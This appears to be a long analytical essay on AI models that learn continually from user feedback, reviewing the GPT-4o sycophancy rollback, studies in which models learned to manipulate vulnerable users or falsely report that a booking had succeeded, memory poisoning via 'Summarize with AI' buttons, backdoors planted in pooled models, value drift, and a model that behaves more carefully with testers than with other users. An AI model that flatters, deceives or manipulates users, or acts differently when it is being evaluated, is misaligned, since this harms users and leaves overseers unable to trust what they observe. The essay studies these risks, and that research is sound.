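When thumbs count for 10%, the honest answer scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. At 30% the scores are 0.71 and 0.69, and at 40% the flattering answer leads by 0.72 to 0.68. The lead changes at one third, so a company could make two or three modest changes that each look harmless but together reward flattery. Real training involves many kinds of answer, so behaviour would probably shift more gradually.

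Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experienced staff talk to the model, checked its safety and ran an A/B test, which compared a small number of users who got the new version with users who had the old one. The automated test results were good, but none of the automated tests in the release process measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. People in the A/B test liked the new version. Some of the staff who tried it thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the automated and A/B test results were good. It later called this the wrong decision.

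The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by the rate of thumbs up and thumbs down, which the model had just been trained to improve. Users' approval of flattery, which had made the model flattering in training, would also raise its score in the test.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

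OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems such as deception or a bad personality could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and announce even small updates. In the shorter account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and offer more personalisation.

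### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2%

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested how far a model might go to get a thumbs up. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had trained to be safe, and used other AI models to play its users. They had the model talk to these simulated users, trained it on their ratings, and repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

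The researchers chose four situations in which they expected trouble:

| Situation | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip | A ticket, though the booking tool failed out of the user's sight | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
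| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To omit the dangers, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | An answer to a question that revealed the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model began to behave in these ways within a few rounds, even though its earlier safety training discouraged most of them. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion weights, also became more harmful.

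In these first experiments every simulated user would reward bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people value an unwelcome truth. So Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding well to harmful encouragement. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the notes for the other users implied that they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable users and to give everyone else proper advice. It did so even when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible, because other differences in the notes were enough to tell the groups apart.

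Two remedies did less than the researchers had expected. They mixed examples from standard safety training into every round, but the model remained harmful even when these were as much as 75% of the data. They also had a second AI model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In the booking experiment, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from taking the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was worse at catching this.

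Standard tests were also poor at detecting the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Extra safety training improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour. An AI judge could recognise the more blatant cases by reading the model's answers to the kinds of users the model had trained on, but usually only the developer has those conversations.

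No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues call their advice experiment unrealistic. The results show that training can find and exploit a small group who reward harmful answers, provided that the model can recognise them. They do not show how many such people use chatbots or how reliably a model could recognise them in practice. Recognising them is harder among paid raters, because the model normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. A chatbot with a memory of its user has a great deal, and Williams and colleagues expect the problem to be worse if each user has a private adapter.

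### How harm can raise the average

An invented example shows why a company might miss this kind of targeting. Suppose that 98% of users approve of 70% of a model's answers, while the other 2% approve of only 30%, perhaps because it keeps advising them against something they want to do. A new version treats the 98% exactly as before but manipulates the 2%, and their approval rises to 95%. Average approval before and after is

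$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.30 = 0.692$$

$$0.98 \times 0.70 + 0.02 \times 0.95 = 0.705$$

The company would see average approval rise by 1.3 percentage points. In an A/B test with 10,000 rated answers for each version, that would be just enough to pass the usual test of statistical significance. Even if the new version were slightly worse for the 98% and their approval fell by one point, the average would still rise by about 0.3 points.

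Reading conversations would help only if staff read enough of them. A random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none from the manipulated group. The company could instead measure approval separately for different kinds of user, and a jump of 65 points in one group would stand out. But it would have to know which group to look at, and the jump could also mean that the model had become useful to people it hadn't helped before. To tell the difference, the company would need evidence other than approval, such as whether those users were better off a month later.

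### Do users' reactions cause flattery?

Training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have made GPT-4o more sycophantic, but models also learn to flatter from other sources. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models whose developers had published a checkpoint from each stage of training. They tested whether each checkpoint agreed with a user's opinions, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and protected the user's self-image when giving advice.

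After fine-tuning on example answers, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they would after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. These results suggest that the developer's choice of training text matters more than many researchers had assumed.

However, Yang and colleagues studied published preference datasets, not the live reactions of people using a product. In contrast to their findings, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training to match people's preferences amplified sycophancy.

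The findings are compatible if the effect depends on which answers receive high rewards. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy rises when flattering answers are more common among high-reward answers than among the model's answers overall. For example, suppose a model flatters in 30% of its answers, for whatever reason. Training will increase flattery if 50% of its highest-scoring answers are flattering, and reduce it if only 20% are.

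Whether flattery scores highly seems to depend on who is judging. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, compared three collections of human judgements. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. The winner was more agreeable than the loser in 28.4% of cases and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers built from the judgements of annotators in five countries.

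The difference was largest where agreement would do harm. When a user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena users favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so this is not a clean comparison of users with annotators. But a chatbot's thumbs-up button is more like Chatbot Arena, because in both, people judge answers to their own questions.

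Memory can increase flattery without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with a profile of the user placed just before the user's message, and inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points. The users were invented and an AI model graded the answers, though it matched human graders more than 90% of the time. OpenAI wrote in its longer account that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' later result suggests that the personalisation OpenAI promised after April could make sycophancy worse.

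Users' reactions also leave out other people's interests. In the experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants talked to a chatbot about their conflicts with other people. Those given a sycophantic chatbot trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and said they were more likely to return, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The sycophantic chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. A company that trained a model on these participants' reactions would reward advice that left them less willing to repair the conflict, with no feedback from the other people involved.

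### Hearts, engagement and return visits

Meta has published two detailed accounts of training chatbots on what real users did. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when users would attach a heart emoji to an answer from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. They then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. The weights for helpfulness and safety were fixed at 0.7 and 0.3. Meta tested all three versions on users, with at least a million prompts for each.

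| Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | Up 9.7% | Down 4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | Up 28% | Down 16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. The most heavily trained version sometimes did so repeatedly to users who had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Whether training on reactions produces a model that keeps people talking therefore depends on what people are doing when they react.

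The 28% gain amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is less certain, with a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even a justified one, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, and both versions became somewhat less safe. Meta's researchers considered the middle version a reasonable compromise.

The second account, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained each version on conversations with earlier ones. Hired annotators supplied most of the reward by judging which answers were more engaging. Users' behaviour played a smaller part. Meta chose training examples partly by predicting whether users would continue the conversation or give a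 thumbs up.

Seven of the eight versions Meta released publicly increased engagement in week-long A/B tests. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users engaged with them. The model also improved in ways that users would probably welcome. Needless refusals fell from more than 20% of answers to under 5% in tests on users' conversations, and the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions.

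The twelfth version failed. A reward model trained on users' conversations scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, but active users engaged with it 2.9% less. It also used far too many emoji. Training had pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored too highly. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning sign and aims for about 60%.

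Meta discovered this mistake because engagement fell. A version that increased engagement by flattering people would have passed the same test, just as the new GPT-4o passed OpenAI's tests. The main measures of answers that Nie and colleagues list cover tone, formatting, refusals and obedience to instructions, but not flattery. The researchers count the rise in positive-toned answers, from about 45% to 60%, as an improvement.

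Meta's results also support Cursor's preference for fresh data. Active users used a model 10.6% more when it was trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version than when it was trained on older prompts.

Tests by Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, show that a good result can be misleading. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 things a user might do next, such as agree, complain, gain an insight or come back within a certain number of days. They could then choose answers by giving each prediction a positive or negative weight, and test the choice on simulated users.

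Rewarding agreement alone achieved more than 90% of the gain in predicted return visits that Zhu and colleagues got from rewarding a balanced mix of 26 signals. Rewards of this kind also reduced signs of distress, but users were writing shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that users were disclosing less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages, by contrast, drew out distress and rumination. The balanced mix raised positive feeling and appreciation and left distress about the same.

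Slingshot then trained a model on the balanced mix and gave it to real users. More of them kept coming back, and their conversations showed more signs of progress. This is one of the better results for learning from users, although the company ran the study itself and did not measure symptoms in the trial. Zhu and colleagues argue that people have to return before the chatbot can help them, and that heavier use of Ash goes with greater improvement in depression scores. But people who are getting better may also find it easier to keep using an app.

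Other attempts have helped users too. Kleine Buening and colleagues made small models somewhat better at following instructions by training them on old chats, and Cursor's customers now see fewer unwanted suggestions. These successes tend to correct faults that users notice at once, while the failures more often harm users later or harm other people.

### Tay and recommender systems

Users can also mislead a model on purpose. The usual example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within about a day, after users provoked it into posting racist abuse. Some of the worst posts came from a feature that let people tell Tay to repeat their words, which involves no learning. Microsoft has never explained in detail how much Tay learned from the people it talked to, so this well-known case is limited evidence about continual learning.

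Recommender systems have been trained on users' reactions for much longer than chatbots have. They choose which posts, videos or products to show people, and learn from what people click on or watch. Williams and colleagues point out that companies already retrain these systems repeatedly on fresh reactions, for much the same commercial reasons that would apply to chatbots. They also cite research, much of it with simulated users, in which a recommender that maximised positive reactions had an incentive to change what people wanted.

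Studies of real platforms have had mixed results. Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, found that Twitter's ranking, which was trained on users' clicks, showed people more angry and hostile political posts than a chronological feed would have. When asked, users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them.

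The effect on people's beliefs may be small. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political polarisation did not change significantly. The experiment suggests that learning from reactions increases use without quickly changing political attitudes. It could not test slower effects, or what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed and people began to write different posts in response.

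The recommender studies cannot show whether a chatbot influences people more or less than a feed does. It might influence them more, because it writes its answer for one person and can respond to her objections, or less, because many people use it for practical tasks and can check the results.

### Which of these systems were continual learners?

Most of the evidence comes from the ordinary retraining of frozen models.

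| Case | What changed, and when | Continual learning? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, in occasional updates several weeks or months apart | No, ordinary retraining |
| Williams and colleagues | Weights, after each round of simulated conversations | A close imitation, without real users |
| Meta AI and hearts | Weights, in separate training runs for a test | No, ordinary retraining |
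| Meta's AI characters | Weights, in 15 versions over about 15 months | Repeated ordinary retraining |
| Ash's trained model | Weights, before a live test | No, ordinary retraining |
| Ash's instructions | Text, after each cycle of conversations and tests | Yes, by the broad definition |
| Tay | Unclear | Possibly |

The second entry for Ash comes from *SAGE* (2026), which describes a separate system that rewrites the chatbot's standing instructions. In each cycle, Slingshot gives users the best instructions so far, uses their conversations to write new versions, and tests those on users. The main goal is for users to return the next day, partly because Slingshot can record this automatically, whereas few users reliably fill in questionnaires about their symptoms. The system combines what it learns from many users into instructions that staff can read, but staff could still approve an instruction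 that sounds kind and makes people dependent.

Cursor's Composer comes closer to a continual learner than any of the cases in the table where real users' reactions changed a model's weights. The lessons about rewards probably apply to continual learners too, because a thumbs up favours the same answers whether a company trains on it tonight or in three months. But the company would have less time to notice a mistake. OpenAI needed about two days after the full release to see that GPT-4o had gone wrong. On Composer's five-hour cycle, a company would have released nine more versions by then, each trained on people's reactions to a model that was already flattering them.

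## Is the loop back to a company-owned model the central risk?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, worries less about models that learn from people than about who will own those models. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning*, a mid-2025 issue of his newsletter Interconnects, he warned that "a rapid and personalized feedback loop back to some company owned AI system" could lead to all kinds of dystopian outcomes. He would be happy to have continual learning "without corporate misaligned incentives", but as things stand, he would rather companies did not offer it to the public.

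Lambert compares such a model to TikTok's feed, which can learn someone's tastes within minutes. He thinks a chatbot could go much further, because it is a stronger system and people talk to it as they would in private messages. Nobody at the company has to mean any harm, and in an earlier issue of Interconnects about recommender systems, Lambert advised readers to "assume profits" rather than bad intentions.

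As a substitute, he would accept a frozen chatbot with a memory or, once the technology is efficient enough, a model that learns on the user's own machine. He doesn't expect people to lose much by this. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, from August 2025, he argues that increasingly powerful models with better context will eventually seem to learn the way people do. If he is wrong, refusing the loop means giving up a better product.

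Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, quotes Lambert's warning with approval, but in *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook* she applies it to the memory features that he considers the safer choice. She argues that a company can use what a chatbot remembers to keep its users and influence what they buy or believe. It can do this without changing the model's weights.

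Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

- Learning that stays in one account keeps its mistakes there, whereas pooled learning spreads them to everyone.
- The company that owns the model decides what it learns, and earns more when people use it more, depend on it or lose their work to it.
- Users cannot see what the model has learned, and they cannot leave cheaply.
- Who owns the loop therefore matters more than the fact that the model learns.

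Lambert's warning does not depend on the claim about pooling, because it also covers a company's model that learns about only one person. Subramani and co-authors come closer to that claim, since they think opaque memories are more dangerous when many copies of a model share them.

### Do mistakes stay in one account?

Suppose a million people use a chatbot, and each round of learning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of teaching a model something harmful. If each person has a separate model, about 1,000 people are affected in each round. If everyone shares one model with the same chance, nobody is affected in 999 rounds out of 1,000, and all million people are affected in the remaining round. The average is 1,000 people per round either way.

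Pooling therefore does not necessarily harm more people, but it can replace frequent small failures with an occasional very large one. A large failure may be worse than scattered small ones that harm the same number of people in total. If one accountant's assistant learns a wrong tax rule, a colleague may catch the mistake, but the colleague's assistant won't help if it has learned the same rule.

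A shared model should also pick up fewer accidental lessons, because one person's odd habits carry little weight among a million users. Pooling offers less protection against deliberate attacks. Patel asks how a company would stop users from planting backdoors in a shared model, meaning hidden behaviours that a particular phrase sets off. Ordinary users never type the phrase, so even millions of their conversations do little to train the behaviour away. An attacker also has more reason to try, because a successful attack would reach every customer.

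Separate learning doesn't always prevent shared mistakes. If a company trains a private adapter for each customer and rewards every adapter for winning approval, all of them can learn to flatter without exchanging any data.

Outsiders can also influence many private accounts. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Microsoft's security researchers found in February 2026 that 31 companies in 14 industries had tried to plant instructions in chatbots' memories. Each company used "Summarize with AI" buttons to tell the chatbot to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. Anyone who pressed the button could end up with the same bias in their chatbot's memory, even though no two users shared a memory.

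The claim about pooling is most convincing for leaked secrets and backdoors. It is weaker for flattery and other faults that come from the goal the company sets, because that goal can be the same in every account.

### What does the owner gain?

In *Guardian Angels*, Gwern (2025) calls the characters that chatbots play "deeply misaligned with you, and aligned with their owners". He thinks companies want to earn money from users through advertisements and subscriptions while racing to replace those same users. He expects replacing people to be far more profitable than assisting them, because a person who has to check the work slows everything down.

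This is an application of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI does a share f of a job k times faster, and a person does the rest at the old speed, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}$$

Suppose reviewing code used to take up a tenth of a programmer's time. If AI does the other nine-tenths 100 times faster, the whole job goes about 9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make the job more than 10 times faster while the programmer still reviewed everything. Without the programmer, a company could run 10,000 copies of the model at once, so Gwern thinks it has every reason to try removing him.

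A company that sold only frozen models would face the same temptation. It could pay programmers to write training examples and then sell an automatic programmer. The loop adds a supply of corrections that the company would find hard to buy, made by people in thousands of occupations as they use the model.

*Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026) explains how this loop could harm businesses. A firm's staff use a model for their daily work, and the model's developer learns from what they type. As the model improves, the firm relies on it more, and eventually the developer knows enough to sell a competing version of the firm's product. Software, law and finance are among the most exposed industries because what their employees type into the model is close to what the firms sell. A developer that combined many employees' sessions might also learn things about the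 firm that no single employee knows.

Online retail provides a loose precedent. During a European Union investigation, Amazon was accused of using private data from independent sellers on its site to guide its own competing retail business, and it promised to stop.

So far, however, Dinneen and Vagle's argument establishes little more than a motive for this plan. They do not claim to know that any AI developer is pursuing it, and the developers say they do not train on business customers' data. The plan might also fail, because much of what makes a firm good at its work may never appear in anything its staff type, and a developer with strong competitors could not force customers to share their data.

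Subscriptions could bring a company's interests closer to its users'. Suppose a customer pays 20 dollars a month and sends 600 messages that each cost the company one cent to answer. The company makes 14 dollars a month. If the model learns to draw out conversations and she sends 900 messages, the company makes only 11. If the company also showed her advertisements that earned two cents a message, the extra 300 messages would raise its monthly profit by 3 dollars instead of lowering it by 3.

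But a subscription company still gains if she becomes dependent. Suppose the longer conversations become a habit, and her chance of cancelling in any month falls from 10% to 7%. She stays for about 14 months on average instead of 10, so the company's total profit from her rises from 140 dollars to about 157. A model that did its job better might also reduce her chance of cancelling to 7%, and the company couldn't tell from its accounts which had happened.

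Gwern's own plan depends on subscriptions. He wants a start-up to sell each customer a model that learns to act as she would, and he suggests starting with a system that costs more than 1,000 dollars a month. He describes this way of making money as aligned with the user, although he lists subscriptions among the ways that chatbot companies exploit people. The two views are consistent only if something besides the method of payment stops the start-up from exploiting its customers. Gwern would have the start-up treat time spent with the model as something to reduce, and would give its founders most of the votes, which means customers would have to trust the founders.

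Reputation also restrains companies, at least when people can see the harm, as they could when GPT-4o flattered users. Dinneen and Vagle doubt that fear of a scandal would stop a developer from using customers' data if it expected to keep this secret, or if it was so far ahead that customers had to accept it.

### Can users look inside, or leave?

Even text notes, which should be the easiest kind of learning for users to check, have caused trouble. Bogen's team tested the memory settings of several chatbots in 2025. Sometimes a chatbot deleted a memory when asked. At other times it said the memory was gone but, when pressed, revealed that it still had the information. A reader who tried to reproduce this with ChatGPT could not, so the fault may not have been widespread. Bogen also found that users might have to delete both a memory and the conversation it came from. In Grok's standing instructions,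 xAI had told the chatbot never to confirm to users that it had changed or forgotten a memory.

Tech Policy Press' *We Are Not Talking About AI Memory Enough* describes a related problem, in which ChatGPT's summary of what it knows about a user's personal life does not fully match the list of saved memories in her settings. She can delete everything on the list and still not know what the system will draw on later.

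Businesses have lawyers and contracts, but they cannot inspect a developer's training either. Dinneen and Vagle point out that only the developer knows what data it used, so a customer would have to guess that the developer had broken its promise. The promises also have gaps. Anthropic promises not to train models on "Customer Content", which includes the responses its services generate, but it is unclear whether this covers a summary of the customer's sessions that Anthropic makes for itself and never shows the customer. Continual learning would make a breach harder to detect, because a developer could update the model during a session and keep no copy of the data.

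Lock-in makes it harder for customers to leave, which is the usual response to a supplier that nobody can check, and they may have nowhere better to go. Dinneen and Vagle note that Anthropic did not offer Fable 5, which they considered the leading model in August 2026, to organisations that would not let it keep any of their data. Anthropic said that it kept the data for safety work and did not train on it, but customers who wanted the model still had to give up a protection they had previously had.

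Castro (2026), in *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy*, takes a more favourable view of products that adapt to their users. Castro, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, wants governments to strengthen transparency, accountability and users' control rather than hold personalisation back. His view is compatible with Bogen's findings, because her examples involve bad controls and companies could build better ones for text notes.

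Better controls would do less for a model that learns through its weights, because nobody, including the company, can read the weights. Someone who trained a model on her own computer could not read its weights either, but she could keep yesterday's copy, test it against today's and refuse any update she disliked. A company's customer usually has none of these options. The control over versions that comes with ownership may matter more in practice than being able to read the weights.

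### What can a central owner repair?

A company's control over versions can also protect users. OpenAI was able to restore the older GPT-4o for everyone at once. If each user's thumbs-up ratings had trained a private model, there would have been no single version to restore, and many users would have liked the model they had.

Faults in a shared model are also easier to notice. If one in 10,000 people who encounter a harmful behaviour complains about it, a fault in a model shared by the million users would lead to about 100 complaints of the same kind. If only 1,000 private learners picked up the fault, the company would probably receive none.

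*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes other benefits that depend on someone being able to intervene. If an agent behaves badly in a situation its developer had not foreseen, the developer could quickly train it to do better, which might work more reliably than adding a line to its instructions. The developer could also briefly train the model in good character every day before serving it again. If the agent keeps its memories as text, another program can check them for signs of problems. But Subramani and co-authors are unsure whether methods that teach a model new skills would work as well for teaching it good conduct.

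Constant updating makes central testing harder, because, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out, the model goes on changing after the tests.

A company's willingness to fix its model matters as much as its ability to do so. The company has a strong reason to fix a model that leaks secrets or breaks customers' code, because those faults cost it money. It has less reason to look for a fault that could raise its profits, such as flattery. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o did not measure flattery. Central ownership is therefore a better defence against errors and sabotage than against the harms Lambert has in mind.

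### Which dangers need no company?

Other writers see the main danger in the learning itself. Subramani and co-authors think an agent's values could change while it works, for reasons that have little to do with who owns it.

People paid by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and people who work in sales often become more manipulative. An agent that learns on the job from similar work may change in similar ways. Subramani and co-authors cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to do a simulated student's homework without leaving obvious signs that an AI had written it. An agent could learn to hide its work this way from one student on one laptop. Companies influence what agents learn by choosing which jobs to sell them for and whether to correct what they pick up on those jobs.

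An agent's values could also change because it thinks about them. An agent that wants to be helpful, honest and harmless will meet cases in which it cannot be all three, and it may then rank one goal above the others. Developers sometimes encourage this kind of reflection. In the document that sets out Claude's intended character, Anthropic says it hopes Claude will examine its values and come to endorse them.

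New beliefs about the world can also lead to new values. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that being the same person over time is only a matter of psychological continuity, so he reasoned that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. Many readers would welcome that conclusion, but an AI might reach a worse one. If it cared about conscious beings and then decided that consciousness was an illusion, it might stop caring about them.

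Until recently, whatever a model concluded about its values disappeared when the conversation ended. A continual learner could store its conclusions in a text file or in its weights and act on them later. In a small survey by Subramani and co-authors, eight of nine respondents expected such agents to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to significantly change the goals of the first transformative agents. Such changes could happen without a company's involvement, and a private learner that nobody monitors might drift further before anyone noticed.

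Values might then spread from one copy of a model to another. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that some values are especially likely to spread because of their content. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to pass that wish on to later copies, unlike one that only wants to finish today's task. Something like this has already happened with people's help. Some chatbots took on characters that persuaded users to bring them back in other conversations and to post prompts that would help strangers do the same.

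Such values would spread much faster if a company pooled its users' sessions, since every copy would receive the same update. But if everything an agent has learned is in text files, it could also spread its values by copying the files to another machine and starting a new agent with them, without having to steal any weights. Subramani and co-authors think text notes may be more dangerous than learning through weights in this respect, although overall they worry more about opaque shared memories.

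The risk of misuse with open-weight models comes from the lack of company control. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to write scams or attack computers, and no company can filter what it learns or switch it off. Gwern estimates that open models have usually been 6 to 12 months behind the best private ones, so attackers do not have to wait long. If this is the main danger, company ownership is a safeguard, and the specialised open models that Lambert hopes individual users will own would add to the risk.

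When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, some people argued that the world's computer systems would not be ready in time for an open-weight model with the same abilities. Lambert, in *Interconnects*, called this argument "misguided open-weight fearmongering" and wrote that it conflated too many unknowns. Much of the disagreement about company ownership depends on whether people fear criminals or corporations more, because those who fear criminals more will want a company in the loop.

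Concentration of power is the rival account closest to Lambert's, and it requires a powerful owner, though that owner could also be a government. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) describes a personalised service as the product of knowledge about a person and the ability to reason about that knowledge. Reasoning is becoming plentiful as good models multiply, so whoever has the most complete and current picture of a person will be able to offer her the most valuable services. A company could hold that picture as ordinary text, without pooling or changing any weights.

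Pooling could also concentrate power by making one model better than the rest and then giving it to everybody. Patel counts fewer than five prominent AI "minds" today, all of them similar because they trained on much the same data. He expects more variety once models learn from different experiences. That is likely if the lessons stay separate, but much less likely if a few companies merge them all into a few models.

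### Three learners compared

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to tell what ownership contributes. A tax adviser, for example, could use any of three learners. The first runs on her own computer, learns only from her and sends nothing to anyone. The second runs on a company's servers and learns about her, but what it learns stays in her account. The third is a pooled model that belongs to a non-profit organisation and learns from all its users.

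| Danger | Private learner on her machine | Company's learner, lessons stay in her account | Pooled model run by a non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It learns to flatter her | Yes, if it learns from her approval | Yes, and the company may profit | Yes, if it learns from approval |
| It reveals her clients' secrets to other users | No | No, if the separation works | Possible |
| A planted backdoor reaches everyone | No | No, unless the attacker gets into the shared base model | Possible |
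| The owner raises the price once she depends on it | No | Yes | Less likely |
| Her expertise helps others replace her | No | No, if the company keeps its promise | Yes |
| Its values change through work or reflection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| She uses it to commit fraud | Hardest to stop | The company can step in | The non-profit can step in |

Flattery appears in every column because it depends on what the model is rewarded for. Williams and colleagues trained a model that learned to exploit vulnerable users even though no business earned anything from them. The tax adviser's private learner could do the same to her if she rewarded it whenever she felt pleased. She could avoid much of this by training it on something other than her approval. Gwern would train it to predict what she would write or decide, and to ask her when it was unsure. A company could choose that goal too, but it would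 have to give up the extra use that flattery brings.

The company's learner is the most useful test of Lambert's argument because it doesn't pool customers' lessons but is still subject to the company's interests. The adviser's secrets stay in her account, but the company can still decide what her learner is rewarded for. It could reward every customer's learner for recommending products whose makers pay the company. Bogen fears that companies will use what they know about people in this way, to sell them things or influence their political views. None of this requires sharing the adviser's information with other customers, so keeping the lessons in one account does little to protect her from the company, although it does protect her privacy.

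Replacing the company with a non-profit removes the shareholders, but a central owner can still decide what everyone's model learns. The non-profit might still want more users, to impress donors or prove its importance. The adviser's expertise would still end up in a model that her competitors use, and some of her clients might no longer need an adviser. A well-intentioned organisation can therefore put people out of work by pooling what they know. Some of those clients would be better off, which makes this harm different in kind from flattery or a leak.

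A non-profit might not stay one either. Gwern doubts that a non-profit could pay for the necessary hardware. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm four years later to raise money for computing.

Gwern is also doubtful about private learners, although he wants people to have models that serve only them. Most people do not want to run their own servers. Home internet connections fail, relatives and thieves can get at the machine, and volunteer software projects can rarely afford full-time security staff. But American law protects data less well once someone has handed it to a company. He therefore expects people to rent secure servers whose operators cannot read what is on them. The adviser would then depend on a supplier again, but one that could not see her data.

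### How much of the risk belongs to the loop?

The loop is central to harms in which a company uses what a model has learned against the people who taught it. These include steering customers towards whatever is profitable for the company, raising prices once they cannot easily leave, and entering their line of business. These harms would largely disappear if the tax adviser owned her learner. There is fairly good evidence that companies would be tempted to do these things, but little evidence yet that AI developers have used continual learning to do them, partly because hardly any of them sell it.

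The risk of leaks and planted backdoors depends more on whether a developer pools what its model learns from different users than on whether it seeks profit. A non-profit that pooled its users' data would face both dangers, while a company that kept each customer's learning separate would largely avoid them. However, a company rushing to overtake a competitor might pool more data and check it less carefully.

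In the case of flattery, a company's incentives make a bad reward more attractive. Approval is easy to measure and tends to rise along with use, so a business has reasons to choose it as the reward and to keep it after the first complaints. Lambert's argument explains why the flattery might last, but not why it starts, since a model can learn to flatter whenever someone rewards it for pleasing people.

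Lambert's conclusion does not hold for changes in an agent's values or for deliberate misuse. An agent with unbounded, opaque updates could become dangerous under any owner, and a responsible company would probably be better placed than a private individual to notice the change and restore an earlier version. If such agents could cause a catastrophe, these risks, even if much less likely, might outweigh all the harm a company could do by overcharging or flattering its customers.

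The claim that ownership matters more than learning is therefore easiest to defend for the consumer chatbots and office tools of the next few years, whose updates will probably be modest. It gets harder as agents work for longer without supervision and change further from the tested version. On either view, the worst arrangement is a pooled model that updates without limits and whose owner profits from what it learns. Its users would be exposed to both the company's incentives and the model's own drift, and the company would have a financial reason not to return to an earlier version.

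## Do safety tests and laws still work when the model keeps changing?

A safety test examines one checkpoint, so its result describes the model customers are using only until the company next updates the weights, which could be six months later or the same night.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to illustrate the problem. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. It then learns from its users for six months. It gets better at exploiting software flaws because security researchers discuss them with it for good reasons. Users who argue with its refusals often turn out to have legitimate jobs, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and behave more carefully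 with testers than with other users.

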